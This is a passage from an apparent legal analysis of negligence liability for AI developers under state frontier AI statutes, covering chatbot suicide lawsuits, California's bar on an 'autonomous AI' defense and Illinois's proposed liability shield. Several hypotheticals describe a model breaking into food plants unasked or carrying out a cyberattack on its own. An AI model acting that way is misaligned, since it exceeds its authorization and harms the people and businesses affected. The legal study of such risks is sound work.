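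The developer of the original model is in a better position because it can argue that C's retraining turned the model into something it hadn't anticipated. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a company's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is harmed, he thinks it may be proper to hold the university liable but not the company, unless the company had reason to distrust the university. In the plant owner's case, the same reasoning would put most of the liability on C, which has $2 million.

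### The same duty with a weaker incentive

Even if the plant owner and the workers win every claim, they can recover only about one cent per dollar of damage. C's investors normally owe nothing beyond the money they put in.

Because C can't lose more than it has, the prospect of bankruptcy also changes its calculation before the attack. If it pays only for attacks that the test would have prevented, the test reduces its own expected liability by

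0.002 × $2 million = $4,000

C would be paying $150,000 to save itself $4,000. The same test has a very different value to a richer firm:

| Developer's assets | Expected harm prevented | Expected liability saved | Does the test pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $400,000 | $4,000 | No |
| $20 million | $400,000 | $40,000 | No |
| $75 million | $400,000 | $150,000 | It breaks even |
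| $200 million or more | $400,000 | $400,000 | Yes |

All four firms are negligent if they skip the test, but only the last has a clear financial reason to run it.

The saving would be larger if a court relaxed the causation rule. Suppose the chance of the attack was 1% without the test and 0.8% with it. A careless C might then have to pay $2 million after any attack, so its expected loss would be 1% of that, or $20,000. A careful C would owe nothing, so the test would save C $20,000, which is still much less than the test costs.

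The owners may have more to lose than the money in C's bank account. If C is a promising company worth $100 million to them, bankruptcy would destroy that value too, and the test would save them $200,000. So the problem is worst for failing companies and for volunteer groups with no business to protect.

Large companies can also face damages they couldn't pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. On his figures, a better safety programme would cost another $40 million and halve the risk. Under strict liability, the programme would reduce the developer's expected loss by 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, which is less than the programme's extra cost. Under negligence, it could save the full 1%, or $50 million, if a jury would accept the better programme as reasonable care. He therefore thinks that negligence gives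 developers a better incentive than strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt them. The advantage disappears if the precaution costs more than the developer's whole expected loss, as it does for C.

Insurance could in principle restore C's incentive to test. An insurer that covered the full $200 million would expect to pay out $400,000 more if C skipped the test, so it could offer a discount of up to $400,000 if C ran it. C would then save money by testing.

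But C has little reason to buy that policy. Most of the premium would cover losses that C could otherwise leave to its victims by going bankrupt. A cheaper policy capped at $10 million wouldn't solve the problem, since the test would save the insurer only 0.002 × $10 million, or $20,000. Customers can require insurance by contract, but people who download free weights usually don't negotiate a contract.

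A legislature could require C to insure, as most states require of drivers. Insurers would then have to set a price, which is easier for cars than for a general-purpose model that people might misuse in thousands of ways. They would also need to know whether a developer's safety tests were any good. If they couldn't tell, they would have to charge careful and careless developers the same, and premiums would give developers no incentive to be careful.

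### The chatbot cases

So far, the main lawsuits against foundation model developers concern chatbots and their users' mental health. The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, against a company that probably fell below the thresholds of today's frontier AI statutes.

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother's complaint, he became dependent on it within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and believed he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character.

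His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Tech Policy Press, her claims included negligence, negligence per se, strict product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants asked the court to dismiss every claim. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling didn't establish that anyone had been careless.

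Most of the case survived. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered two arguments for a duty of care. She found no authority for Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app created a special relationship with Sewell, like a hospital's with a patient in its custody. But she accepted that by releasing the app to the public, the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control, which was enough to establish a duty of care under Florida law. She didn't discuss the company's revenue or how much compute it had used.

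She also allowed the claims for failure to warn and negligence per se. The negligence per se claim relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16. Neither side had argued in depth whether the chatbot's messages fell under that law, so this part of the ruling is a weak precedent. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

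The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. But she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism. The court had also not settled whether it had jurisdiction over the two founders.

Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such cases will end. The outcome of *Garcia* doesn't establish whether he was right, because the case settled in January 2026, along with four related cases, before any jury had considered breach or causation.

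If the acts had been in force while Sewell was using the app, the company probably would not have met their thresholds. The order gives no figure for training compute, but 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million at the chip prices assumed earlier, and the company's entire 2023 funding round was $193 million. Whether it would have met the $500 million revenue threshold is less certain. It would have needed about 4.2 million subscribers paying $9.99 a month for a full year. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, it announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which would have put it over the threshold for that year if the payment counted as gross revenue. But revenue makes no difference under the acts unless the developer has trained a frontier model.

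Even a covered company would probably have had nothing to report to the state, because one boy's death falls far short of the acts' definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI, by contrast, is the kind of developer the acts cover, and it faces the same sort of negligence claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued it in California in August 2025. Seven more suits followed on one day in November. Another, filed in December, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. Several of the complaints allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to release a model one day before Google released its own.

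In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said it had tested the model thoroughly, including for mental health, and had taken reasonable steps. It also alleged that Adam had an existing mental illness. These are ordinary defenses on breach and causation, and C could raise versions of both. Ramakrishnan's article, which covers events up to July 2026, cites complaints and OpenAI's answer but no ruling on whether the company was negligent.

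### AB 316 and the autonomy defense

Now suppose no criminal was involved. A user asks C's model to check one company's software, and the model breaks into the food plants without being asked to. C might want to blame the AI.

In California, C can't argue in its defense that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars that defense for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system, and C modified a model. The section applies equally to OpenAI, to a hobbyist, and to a bank that only uses someone else's model. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, added the section, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (*California § 1714.46*, 2025).

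It is simple, but it may not change many outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defense. Its example of a failed attempt was a Canadian case in which an airline described its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812. Ramakrishnan likewise found no AI developer that had answered a lawsuit by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers that were sued all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

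Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text meets that objection by letting defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So C could argue that it had no reason to expect the break-in, or that the user was careless in giving the model so much access. The plant owner would still have to prove every element of negligence.

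### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence, and where it runs out

Many legal scholars want to replace negligence with stricter rules for AI. Ramakrishnan disagrees, largely because foundation models have many uses and their developers don't collect most of the benefits. For example, a model might teach programming so well that one of its students becomes a hacker. If the developer had to pay for that student's crimes regardless of fault, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher for everyone. Under negligence, a court can ask whether offering the lessons was reasonable.

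He also values negligence for its breadth. Product liability applies to sales and other commercial distribution, so it wouldn't cover a model that thieves stole from a badly secured server, or one that escaped during internal use. It almost certainly wouldn't cover weights that a developer published without any commercial motive, which matters for small and non-profit developers. Negligence can cover all of these.

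Weil objects that negligence law looks only at precautions. If current science offers no way to prevent some dangerous behaviour, he argues, the developer has not failed to take any precaution, and the victim loses. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model despite the danger can itself be the careless act. The cricket and drug cases support this answer, although judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether a company should have engaged in an activity at all.

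His defense is qualified, and he proposes changes to address two of the weaknesses he finds. One is that breach is hard to prove. A victim may need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong, and many of the people who understand these models have worked for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access. He suggests that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the malfunction alone should be enough evidence of carelessness for the case to reach a jury. This would help families like the Raines more than the plant owner, since a model that writes good attack code for a criminal has arguably worked as designed.

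The other weakness is the gap for purely emotional and financial harm, which could leave a child whom a model sexually abuses in conversation with no negligence claim against the developer. A duty to avoid all such harm would go too far. It might, for example, make a company liable to users who grieve when it retires a chatbot they loved. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. New York's highest court set a partial precedent in 2023, when it allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank had reason to know that he might.

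He doesn't think courts can fix the incentive not to investigate. If C tests its model and finds that it is good at attacking factories, the test report may become the plant owner's best evidence. The report helps show that the model could have caused the damage and that C knew of the danger, and that knowledge could expose C to punitive damages (extra damages that punish especially bad conduct). If C doesn't test, there is no such report. C would still risk being found careless for not looking, but the $4,000 calculation suggests that this risk might have little effect on its decision.

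Legislatures could try to reverse the incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that injure someone after failing to look for the danger or disclose it. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might have to pay personally if the company had never hired independent investigators. Extra damages would do little to deter C, which can't pay the ordinary ones. Personal liability might do more, because C's founders would risk their own savings, though these would also be tiny compared with $200 million.

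In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing and that liability alone was inadequate.

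## Deciding whether being left out of a statute is a defense

C's lawyers would also argue that California has already decided how much AI developers must do about dangerous models. The legislature considered the risks, passed SB 53, and chose to bind only developers above the compute threshold. It wrote in its findings that the state should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepted that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may need more legislation then. On this argument, a jury that made C pay $200 million for skipping a test would be imposing, after the event, a burden that lawmakers had decided to spare C.

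C could add that the governor vetoed SB 1047, with its duty of reasonable care, in 2024.

The argument almost certainly fails as a complete defense in California, and probably fails in New York and Illinois. But a narrower version could succeed, so victims' lawyers have reason to plan for it.

### What the acts say about other law

The easiest way for C to win would be to find a sentence in the statute that exempts it from liability. None of the three acts has one. (Legislators know how to write one: an Illinois bill from the same session, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded some developers in so many words.)

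New York's act comes closest to providing a defense, because it expressly exempts universities doing academic research. But the exemption provides only that nothing "in this article" applies to them. If D's five members worked at a New York university, they would have no duties under the act but could still face a negligence suit.

All three acts also contain a savings clause, a provision that leaves other legal duties and claims in place. Section 5(c) of California's SB 53 makes the act's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". Courts may not read those duties to "relieve any party from any duties or obligations imposed under other law", and the duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 30 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* repeats all three phrases. So does section 1424 of the New York State Legislature's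 act, except that its second phrase reads "any other duties".

The words "any party" are important for C because they include C, D and everyone else. If the drafters had worried only that large developers would use the act to escape their other duties, they could have written "any frontier developer", a term that all three acts define. "Other law" includes section 1714 of California's Civil Code, the general rule of ordinary care. In states where that duty comes mainly from judges' decisions, C might argue that "law" means only statutes. But the clause also protects existing "rights or remedies", and a negligence claim is both a right and a remedy.

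C's better reply is that the clause preserves whatever duties C already had, without specifying them. If a court decides that reasonable care never required C to test its model, the clause doesn't create a duty to test. C is right about this, so although the savings clauses rule out the claim that the acts abolished C's duty of care, a court still has to decide what that duty requires.

SB 53's finding that safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care" helps somewhat there. The act requires little more from B before it releases a model than a short transparency report. The finding would be very odd if due care meant only that, so lawmakers must have expected B to owe care under some other law, most obviously negligence law.

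The finding refers only to frontier developers, so C and D can argue that it doesn't apply to them. They would then have to explain why the legislature would expect care from a start-up that trains a large chatbot but none from a company that trains a model to find security flaws in software. New York has the same finding, but the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill had none, so a victim in Illinois would have to rely on the savings clause.

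Another provision of New York's act counts slightly against C. It doesn't prevent a large frontier developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a catastrophe. If A publishes its weights, C retrains the model, and people sue A for what C's version did, A can blame C. It would be strange for lawmakers to protect A's right to blame C while making C immune without saying so.

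### The store without a defibrillator

C might still say that the legislature abolished its duty by implication. Lawyers may argue this by claiming that a statute "occupies the field", meaning that it covers a subject so thoroughly that no room remains for judge-made law. Or they may cite the maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, under which naming some people implies leaving out the rest.

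In *Verdugo v. Target Corp* (2014), the California Supreme Court rejected arguments of both kinds in a case that resembles C's. In August 2008, Mary Ann Verdugo went into cardiac arrest while shopping at a Target store. Paramedics took several minutes to reach the store and a few more to reach her, and they couldn't revive her. The store had no defibrillator, although Target sold them online for about $1,200. Her mother and brother sued for negligence.

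California required defibrillators in gyms ("health studios") but in no other non-medical business. The legislature had considered the danger of cardiac arrest and left out stores like Target, so Target argued that negligence law couldn't require it to have a defibrillator either.

It relied first on a provision that nothing in two of the statutes "may be construed to require a building owner" to install a defibrillator. The court read the provision literally, as limiting what those statutes required without affecting the common law, the law that judges make. The court pointed out that legislators are much more direct when they want to end liability. In 1978 it had allowed claims against hosts who served alcohol to an obviously drunk guest they knew was about to drive. The legislature responded with a law stating that no such host "may be held legally accountable".

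SB 53 has some language of the weaker kind. For example, frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving their smaller models. B might cite this phrase to argue that it had no duty to warn anyone about such an incident. But after *Verdugo*, the phrase shows only that SB 53 itself doesn't require a report.

The court also applied a presumption that statutes don't silently repeal the common law. A judge may find an implied repeal only if there is no rational way to reconcile the two. They are easy to reconcile for C, because SB 53 requires nothing of it and it can satisfy negligence law by testing its model.

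To occupy a field, legislation has to be general and comprehensive, with the conduct, parties, limits and exceptions "minutely described". The defibrillator statutes were fairly detailed, requiring businesses that wanted immunity from suits to check an unused device every 30 days, train an employee for each of the first five devices and write an emergency plan. The court still held that these statutes didn't occupy the field. SB 53 is a weaker candidate, since it deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves large developers to write most of the substance.

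C's best evidence of an occupied field is California's clause overriding city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further and makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". But both clauses divide power between a state and its local governments, and a state court applying state negligence law is exercising the state's power. The California clause may even hurt C, because it shows that when lawmakers chose which other law to displace, they chose only local law.

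As for the maxim, the court saw nothing in the gym mandate incompatible with a common-law duty on other businesses. It gave no weight to a 2009 veto of a bill that would have added golf courses and amusement parks. The same reasoning defeats C's point about SB 1047, because a governor who declines to put a new duty of care in an AI statute leaves the existing duty in the Civil Code unchanged.

The court decided that the statutes left it free to recognise a duty, but it declined to recognise one, so Target won. A business must help customers who fall ill on its premises. But it need not take a burdensome precaution in advance unless the danger is highly foreseeable there, and cardiac arrest is no more likely at a Target than at any other place open to the public. The court also drew on the statutes, taking their long list of conditions for immunity as evidence of how much work a defibrillator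 involves. Appellate courts in Florida, Georgia, Illinois and New York had also declined to require defibrillators.

C would like the same result, with judges leaving AI testing to the legislature. But Target had done nothing to cause the cardiac arrest. The family wanted Target to prepare for a rescue, and courts have always been reluctant to require rescues. C, in contrast, made the model that the plant owner says did the damage.

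C could answer that the court borrowed its test from cases about crimes on business premises, and that a criminal attacked the food plants. But the businesses in those cases had failed to stop a criminal, whereas C gave one a tool. Justice Werdegar, who agreed that Target should win, objected to the borrowing even in *Verdugo*, though she noted that both kinds of claim rested on omissions and not on "any affirmative action by the property owner".

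The case also bears on whether negligence law could have its own size limit. Verdugo's family asked for a duty that would bind only businesses with enough staff and money, to spare the "modest neighborhood dry cleaners". The court refused because it thought the size of a store, its number of customers and its owner's resources were matters for "legislative evaluation and line-drawing". A California court is therefore unlikely to create a duty to test AI models that applies only to rich developers, and for the same reason it probably wouldn't exempt poor ones from such a duty.

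### Compliance, and the aspirin label

Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, compliance with a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that a careful person would have done more. Critics have asked courts to give compliance more weight in product cases, but the drafters of the Restatement's volume on products declined to make that change, according to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*. So A could follow its framework fully and still lose a negligence case. C is in a weaker position because it had no statutory standard to comply with.

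The best authority on C's side is *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), in which the California Supreme Court did adopt a regulatory standard as the standard of care. In March 1986 a mother gave her son, who was under four months old, three tablets of children's aspirin over two days for what looked like a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that studies had linked to aspirin, and it left him blind and severely disabled. The package warned about the disease in English, but his mother could read only Spanish. There was evidence that the manufacturer advertised in Spanish and knew it had many Hispanic customers.

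The boy's lawyers argued that a jury should decide whether the manufacturer should have printed the warning in Spanish. The court disagreed. It acknowledged that judges usually dislike compliance with a rule as a defense, but found "some room" for it when a case involved only the ordinary situation the rule was written for. Federal regulations specified the subjects of the warnings and often the exact words. Federal and state law both required English, and neither normally required another language for aspirin sold in California.

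The court then drew the kind of inference that C needs. California had dozens of laws requiring translations of other documents, many with numerical thresholds, such as 5% of the people served, so the court found it reasonable to infer that lawmakers had "deliberately chosen not to require" Spanish warnings on medicines. It also doubted that judges were the right people to decide the question. The parties agreed that people in the United States spoke more than 148 languages, and if juries decided case by case, manufacturers might feel they had to print warnings in many of them.

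This is still good law. In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), the California Supreme Court cited *Ramirez* for the rule that statutes and regulations may define reasonable care.

C would say that SB 53 is the same sort of choice, because lawmakers knew how to require risk assessments from AI developers and they set a numerical threshold that left C below it. C would add that judges know no more about testing AI models than about translating aspirin labels.

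I don't think the comparison survives a close look at what each legislature had decided.

The lawsuit in *Ramirez* was about which warnings an aspirin package must carry and in what language. Regulators had already decided that, and the manufacturer had complied. Nobody has told C how to test a model that finds security holes, and SB 53 doesn't specify how even A should test one. The act also concerns only catastrophes, and two injured workers and $200 million in damage fall well short of its definition. C would therefore be inferring a decision about ordinary accidents from a statute that doesn't deal with them. SB 53 also has a savings clause, and the *Ramirez* opinion doesn't mention one.

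*Ramirez* is much more useful to C against a narrower claim. Suppose the plant owner argues that C was careless because it never published a safety framework or sent the state a summary of its risks. SB 53 does answer that question. It specifies who must publish and report, and C isn't on the list. A court could sensibly adopt the statutory line as the standard of care for those duties, since a jury that held otherwise would be extending the act to firms that the legislature had left out. The plant owner should therefore base its case on the missing test and the decision to release the weights, and leave the missing paperwork alone. (The paperwork would be a poor basis anyway, because it is hard to show that a published document would have stopped the attack.)

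*Gilead* also suggests a better argument for C than legislative silence. The plaintiffs had taken an HIV drug that they conceded was not defective, but they alleged that Gilead had held back a safer one to protect its profits. The court held that Gilead owed them no duty to bring the second drug to market sooner. Only 30 people had taken part in the early trial comparing the two drugs, any benefit depended on later trials and federal approval, and the threat of liability might discourage research. C could ask for a similar exception for publishing open-weight models because liability would discourage useful research. But C is alleged to have released a model without testing it, whereas the claim against Gilead was about a drug it had not yet sold.

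*Gilead* gives C another possible argument. The court noted that its precedents lend support to the view that a manufacturer's duty covers only defective products, though it didn't settle the point. If a court treated C's model as a product, C could argue that the model had no defect because it wrote attack code as well as its designers intended. The plant owner would reply that a security model with no safeguards against criminals is badly designed.

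### Negligence per se

The plant owner may try to use the statute too. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, and the owner could argue that C was negligent as a matter of law because it made no such assessment.

In California, negligence per se is a presumption under section 669 of the Evidence Code. Under *Hull v. Safeway* (2007), an appeal decision that the legal-research company Alexi quotes, the plaintiff must first show that the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation. The violation must also have caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, and the victim must belong to the group the law protects. If SB 53 doesn't cover C, then C hasn't violated it, and the plant owner can't use the presumption however careless C was.

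The plant owner also can't rely on a duty that a statute places on someone else. The California Supreme Court held that a safety statute didn't create a special duty for homeowners toward a worker who died after violating it himself.

The presumption could matter a great deal to A. Suppose A's framework promises that outside experts will test every model for hacking skills before release, and A releases one without the test. The act requires A to comply with its own framework, so A has also violated the statute. In a suit over the resulting harm, the court could presume that A was negligent unless A showed a justification or excuse. A would answer that the act was meant to prevent catastrophes, not smaller losses, and that argument may well succeed if the loss is $20 million.

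In New York and Illinois, A could also point to clauses providing that the acts create no private right of action. The victim could answer that negligence per se, at least as California courts understand it, changes who has to prove what in an ordinary negligence suit and doesn't create a separate claim. The savings clauses preserve ordinary negligence suits.

Suppose hackers steal the weights of B's model and use them to hurt someone. B doesn't report the theft as the act requires, and a month later the hackers hurt someone else. The attorney general can't fine a developer of B's size. But section 669 requires that the defendant violated a statute, not that the state can punish the violation. The second victim might therefore be able to rely on the reporting duty in a negligence suit against B.

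The second victim would still have to prove that a timely report would have prevented the injury. A judge would also have to agree to use a reporting rule as a standard of care. As Justice Traynor wrote in a 1943 opinion that *Ramirez* quotes, a statutory standard governs civil liability "only because the court accepts it".

A covered developer's statutory duty may lead to a wider one at common law. A separate opinion in *Jabo v. YMCA of San Diego County* reads *Verdugo* to mean that a gym that must own a defibrillator must also make reasonable use of it in an emergency. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, A couldn't ignore an assessment that found its model dangerous. A probably couldn't ignore it anyway, because A creates the risk by releasing the model.

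### Large developers' practices as evidence

Without a statutory violation, the plant owner has to persuade the jury that a reasonably careful developer would have tested the model. The practices of A and its competitors are obvious evidence of this.

Under Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third)*, departing from the custom of others in like circumstances is evidence of negligence if it increases the risk, and following custom is evidence of care. Neither is conclusive, but a departure can weigh heavily in practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented standards and customs as "strongly probative of negligence".

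The classic case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges in 1928 when a gale sank the barges. Radio bulletins had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A small developer therefore can't excuse itself by proving that other small developers don't test their models either.

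A statute that doesn't bind C could still help C's victims by making A's practices public. A jury might learn what large developers do from the frameworks that SB 53 makes them publish. SB 53 contains a finding that the major developers have established the use and publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice", and New York's act has a matching one. An expert witness for the plant owner could read several frameworks, find that they all provide for testing a model's hacking skills before release, and tell the jury that C skipped a normal step.

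It is less clear whether the jury should see the statute itself. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), the California Supreme Court described a long-standing rule that plaintiffs may use statutes to establish the standard of care. The legislature made an exception in 1971, barring the use of state workplace-safety rules in some suits by injured employees. SB 53 contains no such bar. But the usual reason for showing jurors a statute is that the defendant broke it. A judge might keep SB 53 out of C's trial for fear that jurors would assume C had broken it, and still admit the expert's evidence about what developers do.

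C would object that it isn't A, which has $5 billion in revenue and a general-purpose model that a great many people use. Such differences can matter, because the Restatement compares people "in like circumstances". But they don't help C with the missing test, because C chose to publish a model specialised in security and, on the figures used earlier, the test was worth its cost.

They can help D a good deal. Suppose A spends $4 million a year on a team that watches for misuse around the clock, and that this lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is

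0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

so A would be careless not to have the team. D's biology model has 300 users. An identical team might lower D's risk by only a thousandth as much, or 0.001 percentage points, which is worth

0.00001 × $1 billion = $10,000

D would not be negligent for declining to spend $4 million to save $10,000. But suppose a specialist could check whether D's model helps to design dangerous viruses for $3,000, and the check would lower the risk by the same 0.001 percentage points. D should pay for it. A jury has to weigh each precaution separately, and the fact that A takes one supports, but does not prove, the claim that D should too.

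As with C, the size of D's budget doesn't matter. If D's model were unusually good at designing viruses, a court applying *The T.J. Hooper* could require D to take precautions that no large chatbot company takes.

Using published frameworks this way creates two problems. If every promise in A's framework may turn up in a lawsuit, A's lawyers have a reason to make the promises vague, and SB 53 leaves them plenty of freedom to do so. But A might also want juries to hold its smaller competitors to practices that only A can easily afford. Judges can limit both problems by requiring evidence of why a precaution was worth its cost, not just that a large company had written it down.

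### Answers for the four developers

The answers for C assume that the acts don't cover it. If a court decided that they did, C could no longer use the argument from silence, and its victims might be able to rely on negligence per se.

| Developer | Do the acts protect it from a negligence claim? | Can a victim use negligence per se? | What else can a victim use to show carelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|
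| A | No. Complying with the acts and its own framework is helpful evidence, but a jury can require more | Yes, if A broke an act or its framework and this caused the kind of harm the act was meant to prevent | A's own framework and reports, and the practices of other large developers |
| B | No. Publishing the short transparency report is very weak evidence of care | Possibly, for example after an unreported incident, even though the state can't fine B | Large developers' practices, where B's model poses similar risks |
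| C | Almost certainly not in California, and probably not elsewhere. It has a good defense to a claim that it should have published a framework | No | Evidence that developers of similar models test for hacking skills before release |
| D | The same as C | No | Practices of other biology-model developers, and any cheap precaution that was worth its cost even if nobody else takes it |

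## Comparing proposals for an express liability shield

C's lawyers have to argue from silence because none of the three acts expressly protects developers from lawsuits. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that did, Senate Bill 3444, which the General Assembly never enacted. Under the bill, a developer of a frontier model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions. A, with $5 billion in revenue, could have met those conditions, but D could not.

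### What SB 3444 would have protected

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either someone uses the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. If A's model carried out a $2 billion cyberattack on its own, the shield could apply. If a hacker directed the same attack step by step, the shield would not apply, and A would be subject to ordinary negligence law. C's attack on the food plants, with two injuries and $200 million in damage, falls well below both thresholds.

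The bill covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the cost test would have covered some developers that the three acts leave out. The bill had no revenue threshold, so B qualified too. It also didn't require the model to be a foundation model, but D still falls well short because its training run cost about $2.8 million at those prices.

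A liability shield would give C a reason to want to be covered. In California, C wants to argue that its own 3 × 10^25 operations don't make it a frontier developer. After a catastrophe in Illinois, C would want to argue that it had trained a model whose total compute was 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the victims would dispute that. SB 3444 had no rule for adding up the compute of successive developers, so either side might have won.

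A covered developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means, roughly, knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway when it would have been easy to reduce. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who thought this set the bar "very low" for companies doing something highly dangerous. The law often makes such companies pay for harm they cause, whatever their state of mind.

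The developer also had to publish a safety and security protocol, a high-level summary of how it tests for critical harms, what results would worry it, how it responds to such results and how it protects its model weights. When it released the model, it had to publish a transparency report summarizing the test results. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests. It let developers redact "proprietary information", and it waived both requirements if the developer had already evaluated a similar model and didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in the new one.

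The developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, that wording would let A promise to monitor its users for attempts to build weapons, stop monitoring the day after release, and keep the shield.

A developer that already had a similar protocol had two easier routes. It could commit to the safety and security rules that the European Union adopts under Article 56 of its AI Act, which deals with codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation and let the government release information about the evaluations of public models. Either step would count as compliance with the whole subsection that set out the shield, including, on the face of it, the exception for recklessness. A judge would probably have read this as waiving only the paperwork, but A's lawyers could have argued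 that it waived the exception too.

A might not have needed even these, because compliance with another state's substantially similar framework counted as compliance with the Illinois bill. The documents A already publishes for California could have been enough to earn it the shield.

### Less liability for a bigger disaster

Suppose A could spend $4 million on a system that stops its model from attacking computers on its own initiative, and that the system would lower the chance of a serious attack by one percentage point. If such an attack would do $900 million in damage, the system prevents expected harm of

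0.01 × $900 million = $9 million

The damage is below the $1 billion threshold, so A would be liable under the ordinary rules and would save up to $9 million by spending $4 million. If the attack would do $1.5 billion in damage, the system would prevent $15 million in expected harm. But the shield would then apply, so the system would save A nothing in damages unless a jury would call A reckless. A would still care about its customers and reputation, but its legal incentive would disappear once the harm became catastrophic.

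Ramakrishnan worried that negligence law discourages developers from investigating dangers, and the exception for recklessness could make this worse. The exception depends on what a developer knew, which is easier to prove if the developer tested for the danger and wrote down the result.

The contrast with D is even odder. Suppose someone uses D's biology model to make a virus that kills 200 people. The families would have to prove only that D failed to take reasonable care, but D could pay them almost nothing. If the person had used A's model instead, the families would have to prove that A was reckless, even though A could pay them a good deal. D couldn't have earned the shield even by publishing the same documents as A, or better ones, because its model was too small.

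### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that the bill offered a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, called it "pretty indefensible".

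The public probably disliked the idea as well, though the evidence is thin. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question didn't mention the conditions a company would have to meet.

In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward coordinated national standards and had said nothing about the safe harbor.

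That explanation is hard to accept. Developers had to follow the publication rules in SB 3444 only if they wanted the shield, and faced no penalty for ignoring them, so without the shield the bill would have had almost nothing left to support. Its sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

The bill never came to a vote. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Model Safety*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead, which became the Illinois act when the governor signed it in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

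### Protection in return for certification

An obvious weakness of SB 3444 is that nobody would have checked the developer's protocol. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally proposed that private bodies inspect and certify AI models, and that certification protect against lawsuits.

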